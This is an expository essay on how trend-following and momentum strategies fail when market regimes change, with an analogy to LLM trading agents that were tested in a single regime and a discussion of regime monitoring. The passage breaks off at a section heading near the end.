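# When market conditions change: what the failures of trend-following and timing strategies predict about AI agents tested in only one regime

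## Market regimes, timing rules and distribution shift

Market timing means using past data to decide when to own an asset, when to stay out of it and when to bet against it. A timing rule makes those decisions mechanically, using a record of prices to set a position. The best-known kind is trend following, which buys assets that have risen and sells those that have fallen. Trend-following rules have made money over long histories, but they have also lost heavily in short periods, usually around the end of a long rise or fall.

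Economists call such endings changes of regime. A regime is a period when the process that generates the data keeps roughly the same statistical properties, such as average returns and volatility (the typical size of the ups and downs). A rule that suits one regime may do badly in the next. Daniel and Moskowitz showed in *Momentum Crashes* (2014) that cross-sectional momentum, a close relative of trend following, has crashed when markets rebounded from long falls.

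People who build AI agents face a similar problem. They test an agent under one set of conditions, then use it under whatever conditions follow. The closest case is an LLM agent that trades, meaning a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that places orders through software tools. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, found that two such agents took too little risk in rising years and too much in falling ones. It is less clear whether the history of timing rules is a guide to AI agents in general, and judging that requires some terms from both fields.

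### Three ways to date a regime

Analysts have to infer regimes from prices because they can't observe them directly. Which months count as a "bull market" (a period of generally rising prices) or a "bear market" (a period of generally falling prices) depends on the method they use.

The simplest method labels whole calendar years. Li and colleagues compare the level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on the first and last trading days of each year. A rise of 20 per cent or more makes a bull year, a fall of 20 per cent or more makes a bear year, and anything in between is sideways. These labels are fine for sorting past results but useless for making decisions during the year, because they are not known until its last trading day. An agent trading in February 2008 could not have known that it was in a bear year.

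Daniel and Moskowitz flag a month as a bear month if the US market's return over the preceding 24 months was negative, which was true of 183 of the 1,035 months from January 1927 to March 2013. Anyone could have computed this flag before the month began, but it reacts slowly. If the market gained 30 per cent in the first year of the window, it must then fall by about 23 per cent before the flag switches on. The flag also switches off late, because losses stay in the window for two years.

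The third method treats the regime as a hidden state and estimates how probable each state is. The economist James Hamilton proposed a model of this kind in 1989 to describe recessions, and Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, sets out a simple version with two states:

yₜ = m(sₜ) + εₜ, with Prob(sₜ = j | sₜ₋₁ = i) = pᵢⱼ

Here yₜ is economic growth in quarter t, sₜ is the hidden state (1 for expansion, 2 for recession), m is average growth in that state, and εₜ is random noise. The pᵢⱼ are the chances of staying in a state or switching. Official US recession dates imply average growth of 4.5 per cent a year in expansions and −1.2 per cent in recessions, with noise of 3.5 points. An expansion has a 95 per cent chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession has a 78 per cent chance.

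The model updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule with each new growth figure. It multiplies the predicted probability of each state by how likely the figure is in that state, then rescales the two results so that they add up to one. Suppose an analyst is certain that last quarter was an expansion, and the model gives recession a 5 per cent chance this quarter. Growth then comes in at −2 per cent, a figure about five and a half times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, and the probability of recession rises to 22 per cent. A second quarter at −2 per cent takes it to 60 per cent, and a third to 84 per cent. The model responds slowly because growth is noisy enough that expansions also include bad quarters.

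An estimate of the hidden state that uses data only up to the quarter in question was available at the time. A "smoothed" estimate also uses later data, which makes it more accurate but means it was not available then. Hamilton publishes a recession index that waits one extra quarter and comes out four months after the date it refers to. A historical chart smoothed over the whole sample makes the model look far quicker to detect a change of state than it could have been in use.

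Hindsight can also enter through the model's parameters. Daniel, Jagannathan and Kim (2012), in *Tail Risk in Momentum Strategy Returns*, fitted a model with a "calm" and a "turbulent" state to US share returns. They first used all 978 months from 1929 to 2010, so the estimate for 1932 relied on parameters fitted partly to data from 2009. They then re-estimated the model every month from September 1977, using only data from earlier months. Turbulence was the more probable state in 199 of the 978 months under the first fit and in 79 of 400 under the second, about a fifth each time. The periods differ, so the comparison is loose, but the real-time version at least did not classify every small fluctuation as turbulence.

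Regime labels differed widely in the spring of 2009. US share prices hit bottom in early March, and the market gained 26 per cent from March to May. Li and colleagues classify an example from 2009–2010 as a sideways market. The two-year flag continued to signal a bear market through the spring and in August. The real-time model of Daniel and colleagues gave a 97 per cent probability of turbulence in each month from March to May. None of these is an error, but a statement that a strategy "fails in bear markets" means little unless one knows which rule was used to date the bear market.

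*How to identify and forecast bull and bear markets?* compares rule-based dating with hidden-state models on the S&P 500, scoring each by how well off a cautious investor would be after acting on its output. The rules were better at labelling the past, and the hidden-state models were better at forecasting. So a simple rule is enough for assessing a past test, but a monitor that has to act in real time has more to gain from a hidden-state model like Hamilton's.

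### Three strategies and how to score them

Buy and hold is the passive benchmark for timing rules. For example, an investor buys an index fund at 100, keeps it when it falls to 60, and sells it years later at 130.

Trend followers buy or sell each asset based on its own past return. *Momentum Turning Points* (Garg, Goulding and colleagues, 2021) studies a version that uses the market's return over the past twelve months. If the index stood at 100 a year ago and stands at 108 today, the investor holds the market for the next month. If it stands at 97 today, the investor goes short, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A faster variant uses only the past month's return.

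Cross-sectional momentum compares assets with one another. Daniel and Moskowitz rank all US shares each month by their return over the past year, leaving out the most recent month because recent moves tend to reverse. They buy the top tenth, the winners, and short the bottom tenth, the losers. The strategy earns the difference between the two groups' returns, so it gains 2 per cent if the winners rise by 3 per cent and the losers by 1 per cent. If the winners rise by 5 per cent and the losers by 20 per cent, it loses 15 per cent, even though nearly every investor who simply owned shares made money that month.

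Garg and colleagues call months in which the slow and fast trend rules disagree "turning points". In a "correction", the past year's return is positive but the last month's is negative, and in a "rebound" the signs are reversed. Together, corrections and rebounds made up 35 per cent of months between 1969 and 2018, but most corrections went straight back to rising markets. Garg and colleagues define a bear market as a spell in which both returns are negative, and it lasts 2.2 months on average. Daniel and colleagues estimate that their turbulent state has a 92 per cent chance of continuing from one month to the next, which implies that it lasts about a year on average.

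Analysts usually score a strategy on three measures. The figures below are for the US market over the same fifty years, with returns measured relative to the risk-free rate, the interest rate on short-term government debt.

| Garg and colleagues, 1969–2018 | Buy and hold | 12-month trend rule | 1-month trend rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return (% a year) | 5.91 | 6.46 | 5.30 |
| Volatility (% a year) | 15.64 | 15.62 | 15.66 |
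| Sharpe ratio | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Worst drawdown (%) | −54.4 | −43.4 | −44.5 |
| Beta | 1.00 | 0.15 | −0.23 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, so for buy and hold it is 5.91 / 15.64, or 0.38. For the same average return, steadier gains produce a higher ratio. A drawdown is the fall from a previous peak. The worst drawdown matters because losses compound. After a fall of 54 per cent, an investor needs a gain of about 119 per cent to recover.

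Beta measures how much a portfolio moves when the whole market moves by one per cent. Analysts estimate it by fitting a line,

R − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

where R is the strategy's return, R_m the market's and R_f the risk-free rate. The intercept α is the part of the return that exposure to the market does not explain. A beta estimated over decades can mislead badly. The 12-month rule has a beta of 0.15, which sounds like near-indifference to the market. Yet the rule is always either fully long or fully short, so in any single month its beta is +1 or −1. The calm-looking figure is an average over two opposite bets.

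All of these numbers come from backtests, which simulate a strategy on historical data. The classic error in a backtest is look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not available at the time of the decision. For example, a strategy that sold shares on the first day of every calendar year in which the market fell would do very well in a backtest, but an investor could not have known on that day that the market would fall.

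### Policies, validation and distribution shift

In AI research, a policy is the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. The 12-month rule is a policy that fits on one line: hold the market if the past year's return is zero or more, otherwise short it. Nobody can write down an LLM agent's policy this way, so its developers can only sample it by giving the agent inputs and recording what it does.

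Developers validate a policy on this kind of sample, checking it before use on data they did not use to build it. The samples tend to be small. Li and colleagues list trading agents whose original tests lasted between three months and two years, and the two agents they examine, FinMem and FinAgent, were each tested for six months. Daniel and colleagues estimate that a calm month has a 97 per cent chance of being followed by another. If a six-month test begins in calm conditions, there is therefore roughly an 86 per cent chance that they will remain calm throughout.

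Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people built or tested a system and those in which they use it. It comes in two kinds, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let x be what the agent observes and y what happens next. Then

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

and either factor can change. If P(x) changes, the agent meets unfamiliar inputs. An agent that has only seen calm months, in which the market's volatility is around 3.6 per cent, runs into turbulent ones at 9 per cent. The right response to each situation may be the same as ever, but nobody has checked that the agent will find it. If P(y | x) changes, the inputs can look perfectly ordinary while the right action has become a different one. This is the nastier case, because a policy that performs exactly as it did in testing will now be wrong.

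Cross-sectional momentum is an example of the second kind. The rule's only input is a ranking of shares, and every month has a top tenth and a bottom tenth, so the ranking looks normal even after a market collapse. But the shares that fell furthest in the collapse are mostly those that swing hardest with the market, and the strategy now has a short position in them. Daniel and Moskowitz estimate the strategy's beta at about zero in ordinary months and about −1.2 in bear months. This change doesn't show up in the ranking, but someone who also watches the market's two-year return would see an unusual input. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what the observer measures, and a monitor can detect this one if its designer picks the right variable.

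### Changed results and changed conduct

People say of trading rules and of AI agents alike that their "behaviour shifts" when conditions change. The phrase covers two different things.

In the first, a fixed policy keeps doing the same thing but gets different results. Momentum's instructions, for example, (rank, buy the top tenth, short the bottom tenth) stayed the same throughout the 86 years of data while the market changed. After major market falls, the losers' beta could rise above 3 while the winners' dropped below 0.5, so the same trade became a large bet against a market recovery.

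In the second, the agent itself acts differently. Li and colleagues offer some evidence of this. FinAgent's trading had a beta of 0.76 when they gave it shares that had recently risen strongly, and 0.35 when they gave it low-volatility shares. FinMem's beta fell from 0.52 to 0.20. They interpret this as the agents becoming more defensive. But some of the drop must come from the shares themselves, because low-volatility shares tend to have low betas whoever trades them, so the beta would fall even if the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. To isolate a change in behaviour, one has to examine the agent's orders, or run it on comparable situations from both environments and compare what it does.

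Formally, a language model with frozen parameters is a fixed policy like a trend rule, apart from some randomness, and a trend rule also "acts differently" when it flips from long to short. They differ in what the owner knows beforehand. The owner of the 12-month rule can state its position under any price history, including histories that have never occurred, whereas the owner of an LLM agent knows only what the agent did on the inputs it met. New conditions bring out parts of the policy that no one has examined. Some agents also keep a record of their past. FinMem has a layered memory, and Li and colleagues ran FinAgent with a look-back over fourteen days of its own previous actions, so the same news could produce different orders depending on what came before.

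Timing rules mostly show the first kind of shift, though rules that their owners re-estimate as they go are a partial exception. AI agents can show both kinds, possibly at once. This is the first weak point in the comparison, because finance has a long and detailed record of how constant rules perform when the market changes, but much less evidence about agents that start doing something new.

The first question is what the finance record predicts about AI agents tested in only one regime: how large their losses are likely to be, when they come, and how much of the pattern carries over to systems that do not trade. The second is whether monitoring would catch a regime change fast enough. The usual proposal is regime-aware control, which estimates the current regime and changes the agent's exposure or permissions to match. Its value depends on the detection delay (the time between a change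 of regime and the alarm) and the false-alarm rate (how often the monitor signals a change when none has occurred). Lowering one generally raises the other. In the growth example above, an analyst who waited for 80 per cent certainty of recession needed three bad quarters to reach it, and a trading agent can lose a great deal of money in that time.

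## Theory: why a timing rule's results depend on the regime, and what a test in one regime can show

A timing rule's average return is a weighted sum. Each regime contributes the rule's average return in that regime, multiplied by the share of time the market spends there:

E[R] = f₁μ₁ + f₂μ₂ + … + fₙμₙ

Here fₖ is the frequency of regime k and μₖ is the rule's average return in it. A test run entirely in regime 1 gives an estimate of μ₁. However long it lasts, it can't show the rule's average returns in the other regimes or most of the regimes' frequencies.

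Returns in the four market states defined by Garg and colleagues supply real numbers for this sum. The fourth state, besides corrections, bear months and rebounds, is the "bull" month, in which neither the past year's nor the past month's return is negative. The table gives the US stock market's return in the month after each state, from 1969 to 2018, as an annual rate above the risk-free rate. The two rules' returns follow from the market's, because a short position reverses the sign of the market's return.

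| State | Share of months (%) | Market, next month | 12-month rule | 1-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | 48.3 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Correction | 24.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | −6.5 |
| Bear | 16.7 | −7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Rebound | 10.5 | 9.6 | −9.6 | 9.6 |
| Weighted sum | 100 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The 12-month rule holds the market after a bull or correction month, and those two states cover 73 per cent of months. A test limited to those states could not distinguish the rule from buy and hold. The entire difference between the rule and buy and hold comes from the other 27 per cent of months, where bear months add 2.6 points a year relative to buy and hold and rebound months subtract 2.0. The rule came out ahead because bear months outnumbered rebound months by about eight to five. If that ratio had been below five to four, the rule would have fallen behind, even though neither the rule nor its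 return in any state had changed.

The problem is worse when a regime is rare, because a test is more likely to miss it. Suppose a damaging regime has a 5 per cent chance of occurring in any year, independently of what came before. The chance that ten years pass without it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A rule that earns 3 per cent in ordinary years and loses 60 per cent in the bad one loses an average of 0.15 per cent a year (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 60 = −0.15), yet about 60 per cent of ten-year tests would show a gain of 3 per cent every year. A tester would need 59 years of data for a 95 per cent chance of including the damaging regime at least once.

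Testing a rule without one of the regimes can also make it look worse than it is. CXO Advisory, a site that summarises investment research, describes an out-of-sample test of timing rules on US data from 1930 to 2012. For the S&P 500, the rules' advantage over buy and hold came from severe bear markets, such as those of 1973–74 and 2007–08. The rules lagged buy and hold throughout the 25 years from 1975 to 1999. An investor at the end of 1999 therefore had 25 years of evidence against them, just before two of the bear markets in which they beat buy and hold.

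### The same rule in a short fall and a long one

A small example shows how the μ's come to differ. It applies the 12-month rule to an invented market that, after rising by 1 per cent a month for a year, falls by 3 per cent a month for eight months and then rises by 3 per cent a month. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example adds returns instead of compounding them. The rule is long when the twelve-month sum is exactly zero.

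| Months | Twelve-month sum before each month | Position | Market | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall, 1–4 | 12, 8, 4, 0 | Long | −12 | −12 |
| Fall, 5–8 | −4, −8, −12, −16 | Short | −12 | +12 |
| Recovery, 1–6 | −20, −18, −16, −14, −12, −6 | Short | +18 | −18 |
| Recovery, 7 | 0 | Long | +3 | +3 |

Each month of the fall replaces a +1 in the window with a −3, so the sum drops by 4 a month and takes four months to turn negative. The rule loses 12 per cent in that time and wins it back by month eight. At the bottom it is level, while buy and hold is down 24 per cent. But the window is now full of falling months, so the rule stays short for the first six months of the recovery. By then it has lost 18 per cent, against 6 per cent for buy and hold. (With compounding the losses are 17.0 and 6.4 per cent.)

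If the fall lasts 20 months instead, the rule still loses 12 per cent at the top and 18 per cent at the bottom. In between, it is short for 16 months and gains 48 per cent, so it finishes 18 per cent ahead, while buy and hold loses 42 per cent. Results for other lengths complete the pattern, with both strategies measured six months into the recovery.

| Length of fall (months) | Rule (%) | Buy and hold (%) |
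|---|---|---|
| 6 | −24 | 0 |
| 8 | −18 | −6 |
| 10 | −12 | −12 |
| 14 | 0 | −24 |
| 20 | +18 | −42 |

An owner who had tested the rule in the 20-month fall might reasonably have recorded that it protects against bear markets. Most people would also call the eight-month fall of 24 per cent a bear market, but the rule lost three times as much as buy and hold in that one. So a test "in a bear market" isn't enough if the rule's results depend on how long the fall lasts.

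The slow and fast trend signals disagree in eight of the 14 months in the short history and eight of the 26 in the long one. In real markets, too, a trend rule's results depend on how often the signals disagree. *Breaking Bad Trends* (Goulding, Harvey and Mazzoleni, 2023) applied a 12-month rule to 43 futures markets from 1990 to 2022 and counted these disagreements, which it calls turning points, for each market and year. When a market had six or more in a year, the rule's typical return was negative.

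### Why missing a rise usually costs more than missing a fall

A timer who switches between shares and cash can go wrong by holding cash while shares rise or holding shares while they fall. William Sharpe's *Likely Gains from Market Timing* (1975) examined how often a forecaster had to be right for switching to be profitable. According to *Resilient Market Timing Strategies For Global Equities* (Hsieh, Hodnett and van Rensburg, 2012), Sharpe compared buy and hold, cash and perfect timing over 1929–1972. He put the likely gains at less than 4 per cent a year, and only for managers who were right more than 70 per cent of the time. *The Odds of Profitable Market Timing* (Buzzacchi and Ghezzi, 2021) repeated the exercise with newer data and a better estimate of commissions, and also found that a timer had to be right in about seven years out of ten.

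As Nam (1990), in *Enhancing the timing of the asset allocation process*, points out, Sharpe assumed that the forecaster was equally good at calling rises and falls. It is easy to drop that assumption. Let q be the share of years in which shares beat cash, U their average lead in those years and D their average shortfall in the others. Let p₁ be the forecaster's accuracy in down years and p₂ the accuracy in up years. Then, before costs,

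timer's advantage over buy and hold = (1 − q) · p₁ · D − q · (1 − p₂) · U

The first term is the money saved by sitting out falls, and the second is the money forgone by sitting out rises. For example, if two years in three are up years with a lead of 20 points, and one in three is a down year with a shortfall of 15, the advantage is 5p₁ − 13.3(1 − p₂). A forecaster who is equally accurate in up and down years needs to be right 73 per cent of the time to break even. One who is right in 80 per cent of up years needs only 53 per cent accuracy in down years. One who is right in only half of up years would fall short even if they predicted every down year.

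These made-up figures are close to the published ones. CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts, cites a 1986 study by Chua and Woodward in which timing was profitable with 80 per cent accuracy in bull markets and 50 per cent in bear markets, or with 70 per cent in bull markets and 80 per cent in bear markets. Timing with 50 per cent accuracy in bull markets lost money even with perfect forecasts of bear markets. In *Potential Gains from Stock Market Timing in Canada*, Chua, Woodward and To (1987) simulated timers with different accuracies and found that consistent gains required at least 80 per cent accuracy in both kinds of market. They describe buy and hold as a forecaster with 100 per cent accuracy in bull markets and zero in bear markets, which is hard to beat when the market rises in most years.

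Some investors are less pessimistic about timing. Shilling (1992), in *Market Timing*, calculated that the Dow Jones index returned 11.2 per cent a year from 1946 to 1991, 4.0 per cent without its 50 best months and 19.0 per cent without its 50 worst. AQR's *(So) What If You Miss the Market's N Best Days?* (2025) argues that missing the best days and missing the worst have roughly symmetric effects, so the popular warning about the best days is no argument against timing. That is fair, but it doesn't improve the average timer's prospects, because the asymmetry in the formula comes mostly from rises being more common than falls, and nobody knows the 50 worst months in advance.

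A stronger objection is that a forecaster doesn't need to be right very often if the forecasts also carry some information about the size of returns. Clarke and colleagues argued in *Market Timing with Imperfect Information* (1989) that modest information can bring a substantial advantage. They estimated that a model explaining 9 per cent of the variance of monthly share returns would put a timer 5.9 percentage points a year ahead of buy and hold, before costs. But 9 per cent is a lot compared with the four states of Garg and colleagues, which explain about 1.3 per cent, going by the averages and volatilities they report.

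The accuracy a timer needs also changes with the regime, because q, U and D all do. In a period with no down years, the first term of the formula disappears and no timer, however skilled, can beat buy and hold. The late 1990s were close to such a period. Bauer and Dahlquist (2001), in *Market Timing and Roulette Wheels*, found that buy and hold beat about 99.8 per cent of possible timing sequences between 1995 and 1999, so even a good forecaster would probably have trailed it.

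### The Henriksson–Merton test

Separating skill from a favourable market requires scoring forecasts of rises and falls separately. In *On Market Timing and Investment Performance*, Henriksson and Merton (1981) add the probability of a correct forecast when the market falls (p₁) to the probability of a correct forecast when it rises (p₂). If the sum is 1, the forecasts are worthless, and if it exceeds 1, they have value. A perfect forecaster scores 2. A forecaster who always predicts a rise, whom Henriksson and Merton compare to a stopped clock, scores 0 + 1 = 1 whatever the market does.

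The ordinary hit rate does not distinguish the stopped clock from a forecaster with some skill. In a sample of 60 months, 40 up and 20 down, the stopped clock always predicts a rise and is right 40 times. A second forecaster predicts a fall 20 times and is right 10 times. It therefore calls 30 of the up months correctly and is also right 40 times in all. Both have a hit rate of 67 per cent. But the second forecaster is right in half of the down months (p₁ = 0.5) and three-quarters of the up months (p₂ = 0.75), for a score of 1.25, while the stopped clock scores 1.

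To see whether 1.25 could be luck, the test asks how often an unskilled forecaster with the same number of down calls would do as well. If there are N₁ down months, N₂ up months and n predictions of a fall, the chance of getting exactly x of them right is

P(x) = C(N₁, x) · C(N₂, n − x) / C(N₁ + N₂, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, ten or more correct down calls come up by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Five years of monthly forecasts are therefore just about enough to raise an eyebrow.

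If the sample has no down months, N₁ = 0 and p₁ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The stopped clock, which always predicts an up month, is then right every month. More data from the same regime would improve the estimate of p₂ but still give no estimate of p₁.

Often an outsider sees only a manager's returns and not the forecasts. For that case Henriksson and Merton fit the line

R − R_f = α + β₁x + β₂ · max(0, −x) + ε

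where x is the market's return minus the risk-free rate. The extra term is the payoff of a put option, a contract that pays out when the market falls. β₂ equals (p₁ + p₂ − 1) times the gap between the betas the manager chooses when expecting a rise and when expecting a fall. If the second forecaster above moves fully in and out of the market, β₂ is 0.25, so the forecasts are worth a quarter of a put option that the investor gets for free. In a sample without down months the extra term is always zero, and the regression has no way to estimate β₂.

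The test assumes that p₁ + p₂ stays constant over time and that accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the market's move. Trend rules may not satisfy the first assumption. In the example of the two falls, the same rule was correctly short in 4 of 8 down months in one history and 16 of 20 in the other, so a p₁ measured in one would have been wrong for the other.

### Trend following as an option on large moves

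Merton's put option describes a timer who chooses between shares and cash. A trend follower also goes short, and so can profit from a big move in either direction. Fung and Hsieh (2001), in *The Risk in Hedge Fund Strategies*, modelled this with a lookback straddle, an option that pays the difference between the highest and lowest price an asset reaches over a set period. That is what a trend follower with perfect foresight would earn. If the price ranges between 90 and 130, the straddle pays 40. If it stays between 97 and 105, the straddle pays 8. A buyer who paid a premium of 15 would gain 25 in the first case and lose 7 in the second.

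The example of the two falls fits this description exactly. From the peak to the sixth month of the recovery, the market's range is 24 points in the short fall and 60 in the long one. The rule's result is the range minus 42 points, which gives −18 in the short fall and +18 in the long one. The 42 points correspond to the premium and consist of the 12 points the rule loses before it goes short, the 12 points of the fall that it therefore fails to earn, and the 18 points it loses at the bottom.

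The comparison also works fairly well on actual funds. In a later chapter with the same main title, Fung and Hsieh reproduce a table showing how well different sets of factors explain the average trend-following fund's returns. Straddles on shares, bonds, currencies, interest rates and commodities explain 47.9 per cent of the variance. Eight ordinary asset classes explain 1.0 per cent, and no other set explains more than 7.5 per cent. More than half of the variance remains unexplained, but *Re-evaluating Short- and Long-Term Trend Factors in CTA Replication* (2025) still builds its trend factors from lookback straddles.

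The analogy with buying an option is imperfect because a trend follower doesn't know the cost in advance. Newfound Research, the research arm of an asset manager, notes that an option buyer pays a known premium for protection from sudden reversals, while a trend follower pays nothing at the start and bears the reversals in full. If the market in the example had recovered by 5 per cent a month instead of 3, the rule would have lost 25 points at the bottom instead of 18.

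On this account, a trend follower's results depend much more on whether price moves are large and sustained than on whether prices are rising or falling. A test that covered both a bull and a bear market could still have missed a market that keeps reversing direction, which is where trend followers lose money.

### How little a short record proves

Even within a single regime, a test needs a long time to tell skill from luck. The usual measure is the t-statistic, an average divided by the uncertainty in it, and for a trading strategy it is roughly

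t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years)

Researchers commonly want a t-statistic of at least 2. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.41, the 12-month rule takes about 24 years to reach that threshold. A six-month test, like those of the trading agents FinMem and FinAgent, reaches it only if the Sharpe ratio is above 2.8.

It takes even longer to show that one strategy has a higher average return than another. The 12-month rule beat buy and hold by 0.55 points a year, and the gap between their returns had a volatility of about 20 per cent, based on the state-by-state figures of Garg and colleagues. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 would therefore take over five thousand years. The evidence is stronger after adjusting for the rule's low beta, which gives an alpha of about 5.6 per cent a year and a t-statistic of about 2.6 over the fifty years. Over ten years, the same alpha would give a t-statistic of only 1.1.

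The formula applies only if future years have the same mix of regimes as the sample. A high t-statistic from one regime means that the tester has estimated μ₁ precisely.

All of this applies to someone who tests one rule. Most people test many and keep the best. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), give an approximation for how good the winner will look by luck alone. For N unrelated rules with no skill, each tested on T years of data, the best Sharpe ratio will on average be about

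(1/√T) · [(1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 100 rules the bracket comes to about 2.5. On ten years of data, the best of 100 useless rules should therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, twice what the 12-month rule managed over fifty years. On six months of data it should show about 3.6. A developer who tries 100 versions of a trading agent's instructions on the same six months runs into this problem, though the versions will resemble one another, which makes the effective number smaller.

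Hsieh and colleagues show how easily this happens. One of their strategies leaves the market after a fall of a certain size and returns after a rise of a certain size. They tested it on world share prices from 1970 to 2008, using every combination of thresholds from 0 to 50 per cent in steps of five, 121 versions in all. The version with the best Sharpe ratio beat the index over the same years, as expected, because it was chosen for its performance in those years. Many of the 121 versions must have made nearly the same trades, so the inflation is smaller than the formula implies, but the comparison can't show how much of its advantage would survive on new data.

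Searching for the best settings also ties a rule more closely to its regime. Someone who tuned a trend rule on a history of 20-month falls would choose settings that suit falls of that length, and the backtest would not show that eight-month falls are a problem.

### Reasoning about untested regimes

Testers can learn something about the missing terms. Because hedge funds have short histories, Fung and Hsieh model the rule that a fund follows in terms of market prices. Prices go back much further than the funds do, so an analyst can use them to estimate what the strategy would have earned in crises before the fund existed. A stress test instead runs the rule through an invented history, such as the 20-month fall above, where a few lines of arithmetic were enough to work out what the 12-month rule would do.

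The stress test can estimate μₖ for a regime that nobody has traded through, but not fₖ. It shows that six-month falls hurt the rule most, yet someone still has to judge how often they will happen, and the record may contain few of them. The tester also has to think of the scenario before testing it.

Reasoning about how a rule will behave in another regime can be wrong. Cross-sectional momentum becomes a bet against the market in bear months, even though its design looks market-neutral. Fung and Hsieh's straddles leave half of the variance in fund returns unexplained, so an estimate for an earlier crisis is at least that uncertain.

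The reply is even weaker for an LLM agent, because an invented crash gives only one more sample of its behaviour. A tester can work out that the 12-month rule trails or matches buy and hold in every fall lasting between six and ten months. But an agent's good result in an eight-month crash doesn't guarantee a good result in a nine-month one, or in the same crash with different headlines.

Limits on losses depend less on foresight. If an agent's owner shuts it down for the rest of the year after a 20 per cent loss, a market state that has a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year can cost at most about one percentage point a year on average. This is true however the agent would have behaved in that state, but only if the owner can close its positions at a 20 per cent loss. When prices jump, the loss may already be 30 per cent by the time anyone can trade.

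## Momentum crashes, turning points and the weak years after 2009

Cross-sectional momentum in US shares is close to a real example of the last section's invented rule, which earned 3 per cent in ordinary years and lost 60 per cent in a bad one. Daniel and Moskowitz simulated the strategy over 1927–2013, ignoring trading costs. Past winners earned 15.3 per cent a year above the risk-free rate, while past losers lost 2.5 per cent. The strategy returned 17.9 per cent a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the market.

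The average conceals some terrible months. The table shows the eight worst.

| Month | Momentum (%) | Market, same month (%) | Market, previous two years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1932 | −74.4 | +36.5 | −67.8 |
| July 1932 | −61.0 | +33.6 | −74.9 |
| January 2001 | −49.2 | +3.7 | +10.7 |
| April 2009 | −45.5 | +10.2 | −40.6 |
| September 1939 | −43.8 | +17.0 | −21.5 |
| April 1933 | −43.1 | +38.1 | −59.0 |
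| March 2009 | −42.3 | +9.0 | −44.9 |
| November 2002 | −37.0 | +6.1 | −36.2 |

Fourteen of the 15 worst months for momentum followed a negative two-year market return, and the market rose in all 15. Months that followed a negative two-year return made up less than a fifth of the sample, but about one in 13 of them was among the 15 worst, compared with one in 852 of the other months.

Most of the losses came from the short side. From March to May 2009 the losers rose by 163 per cent and the winners by 8 per cent. In July and August 1932 the losers rose by 232 per cent and the winners by 32 per cent. An investor who held the strategy through those two months lost about 90 per cent.

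Seven of the 15 months fell in the 1930s, four in 2001 and 2002, and three in 2009. The only one between 1940 and 1999 was January 1974, the mildest of the 15, with a loss of 24 per cent. A tester with those 60 years of monthly data would therefore have seen no monthly loss greater than 24 per cent. In the last section's example, 59 years of data had a 95 per cent chance of including a regime that occurs one year in twenty, but these 60 years included no crash on the scale of 1932 or 2009.

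The clustering also weakens the evidence. The fifteen months come from a handful of episodes, so they are not fifteen independent observations, and the pattern could depend heavily on the 1930s. To address this, Daniel and Moskowitz repeated the analysis in other markets. They found similar crashes in Europe, Japan and the UK, and in momentum strategies that trade share indices, commodities, bonds and currencies.

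These crashes unfolded over months, with losses in both July and August 1932, April and May 1933, and March and April 2009. An owner who closed the strategy after a 20 per cent loss would therefore have had a fair chance of getting out near that level. One who checked it only at month-end would have lost 61 per cent by the first check in 1932 and 42 per cent by the first check in 2009.

### Why a crash resembles a sold call option

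The losers' high betas after a market fall explain why the strategy loses in a rebound, but not why it loses so much more then than it gains when the market falls again.

To measure the difference, Daniel and Moskowitz adapted the Henriksson–Merton regression:

R = α + [β₀ + B · (β_B + U · β_U)] · R_m + ε

R is the momentum portfolio's monthly return and R_m the market's. B is 1 in a bear month and 0 otherwise, and U is 1 if the market rises in that month and 0 if it falls. (They also let α differ in bear months.) The estimates are β₀ = −0.032, β_B = −0.661 and β_U = −0.815. Outside bear markets, the portfolio's beta is therefore close to zero. In bear months it is about −0.70 when the market falls and −1.51 when it rises. (One passage of the paper prints −1.796 for the last figure, but the coefficients add up to −1.51.)

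In a bear month, these betas imply a gain of about 7 per cent for momentum if the market falls by 10 per cent, and a loss of about 15 per cent if it rises by 10 per cent. Someone who has sold a call option faces the same lopsided risk. The seller collects a fixed premium but owes the holder the amount by which a price rises above a set level, so the seller owes more as the price climbs.

Debt is one possible explanation. Suppose a firm has assets worth 105 and debts of 100, so that its shares are worth about 5. If the assets gain 5 per cent, to 110.25, the shares more than double in value. If the assets lose 5 per cent, the shares are worth almost nothing. A short seller of those shares can gain 5 at most but can lose many times that. At the start of March 2009 the average firm in the loser group had fallen 84 per cent from its peak, and the group included Citigroup, Bank of America, Ford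 and General Motors. But momentum strategies that trade currencies and commodities show the same asymmetry even though those assets carry no debt, and Daniel and Moskowitz leave the general cause open.

Even these betas understate the worst episodes. A beta of −1.51 and a market gain of 10.2 per cent imply a loss of about 15 per cent in April 2009, a third of the actual 45.5 per cent. That beta is an average over 183 bear months, and the losers' beta, measured over six-month windows, at times reached 4 or 5. Momentum did worse in bear markets with high recent volatility than in calm ones, so the label "bear market" covers months with very different risks. An investor who hedged with betas estimated from past data would still not have avoided the 1932 crash.

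Trend following is more like buying an option than selling one. Rebounds hurt it too, but an investor who is short one unit of the market loses only what the market gains. Over July and August 1932, a simple short position lost about 58 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for momentum. Trend followers more often suffer a series of smaller losses in a market that keeps changing direction.

### Turning points in 43 futures markets

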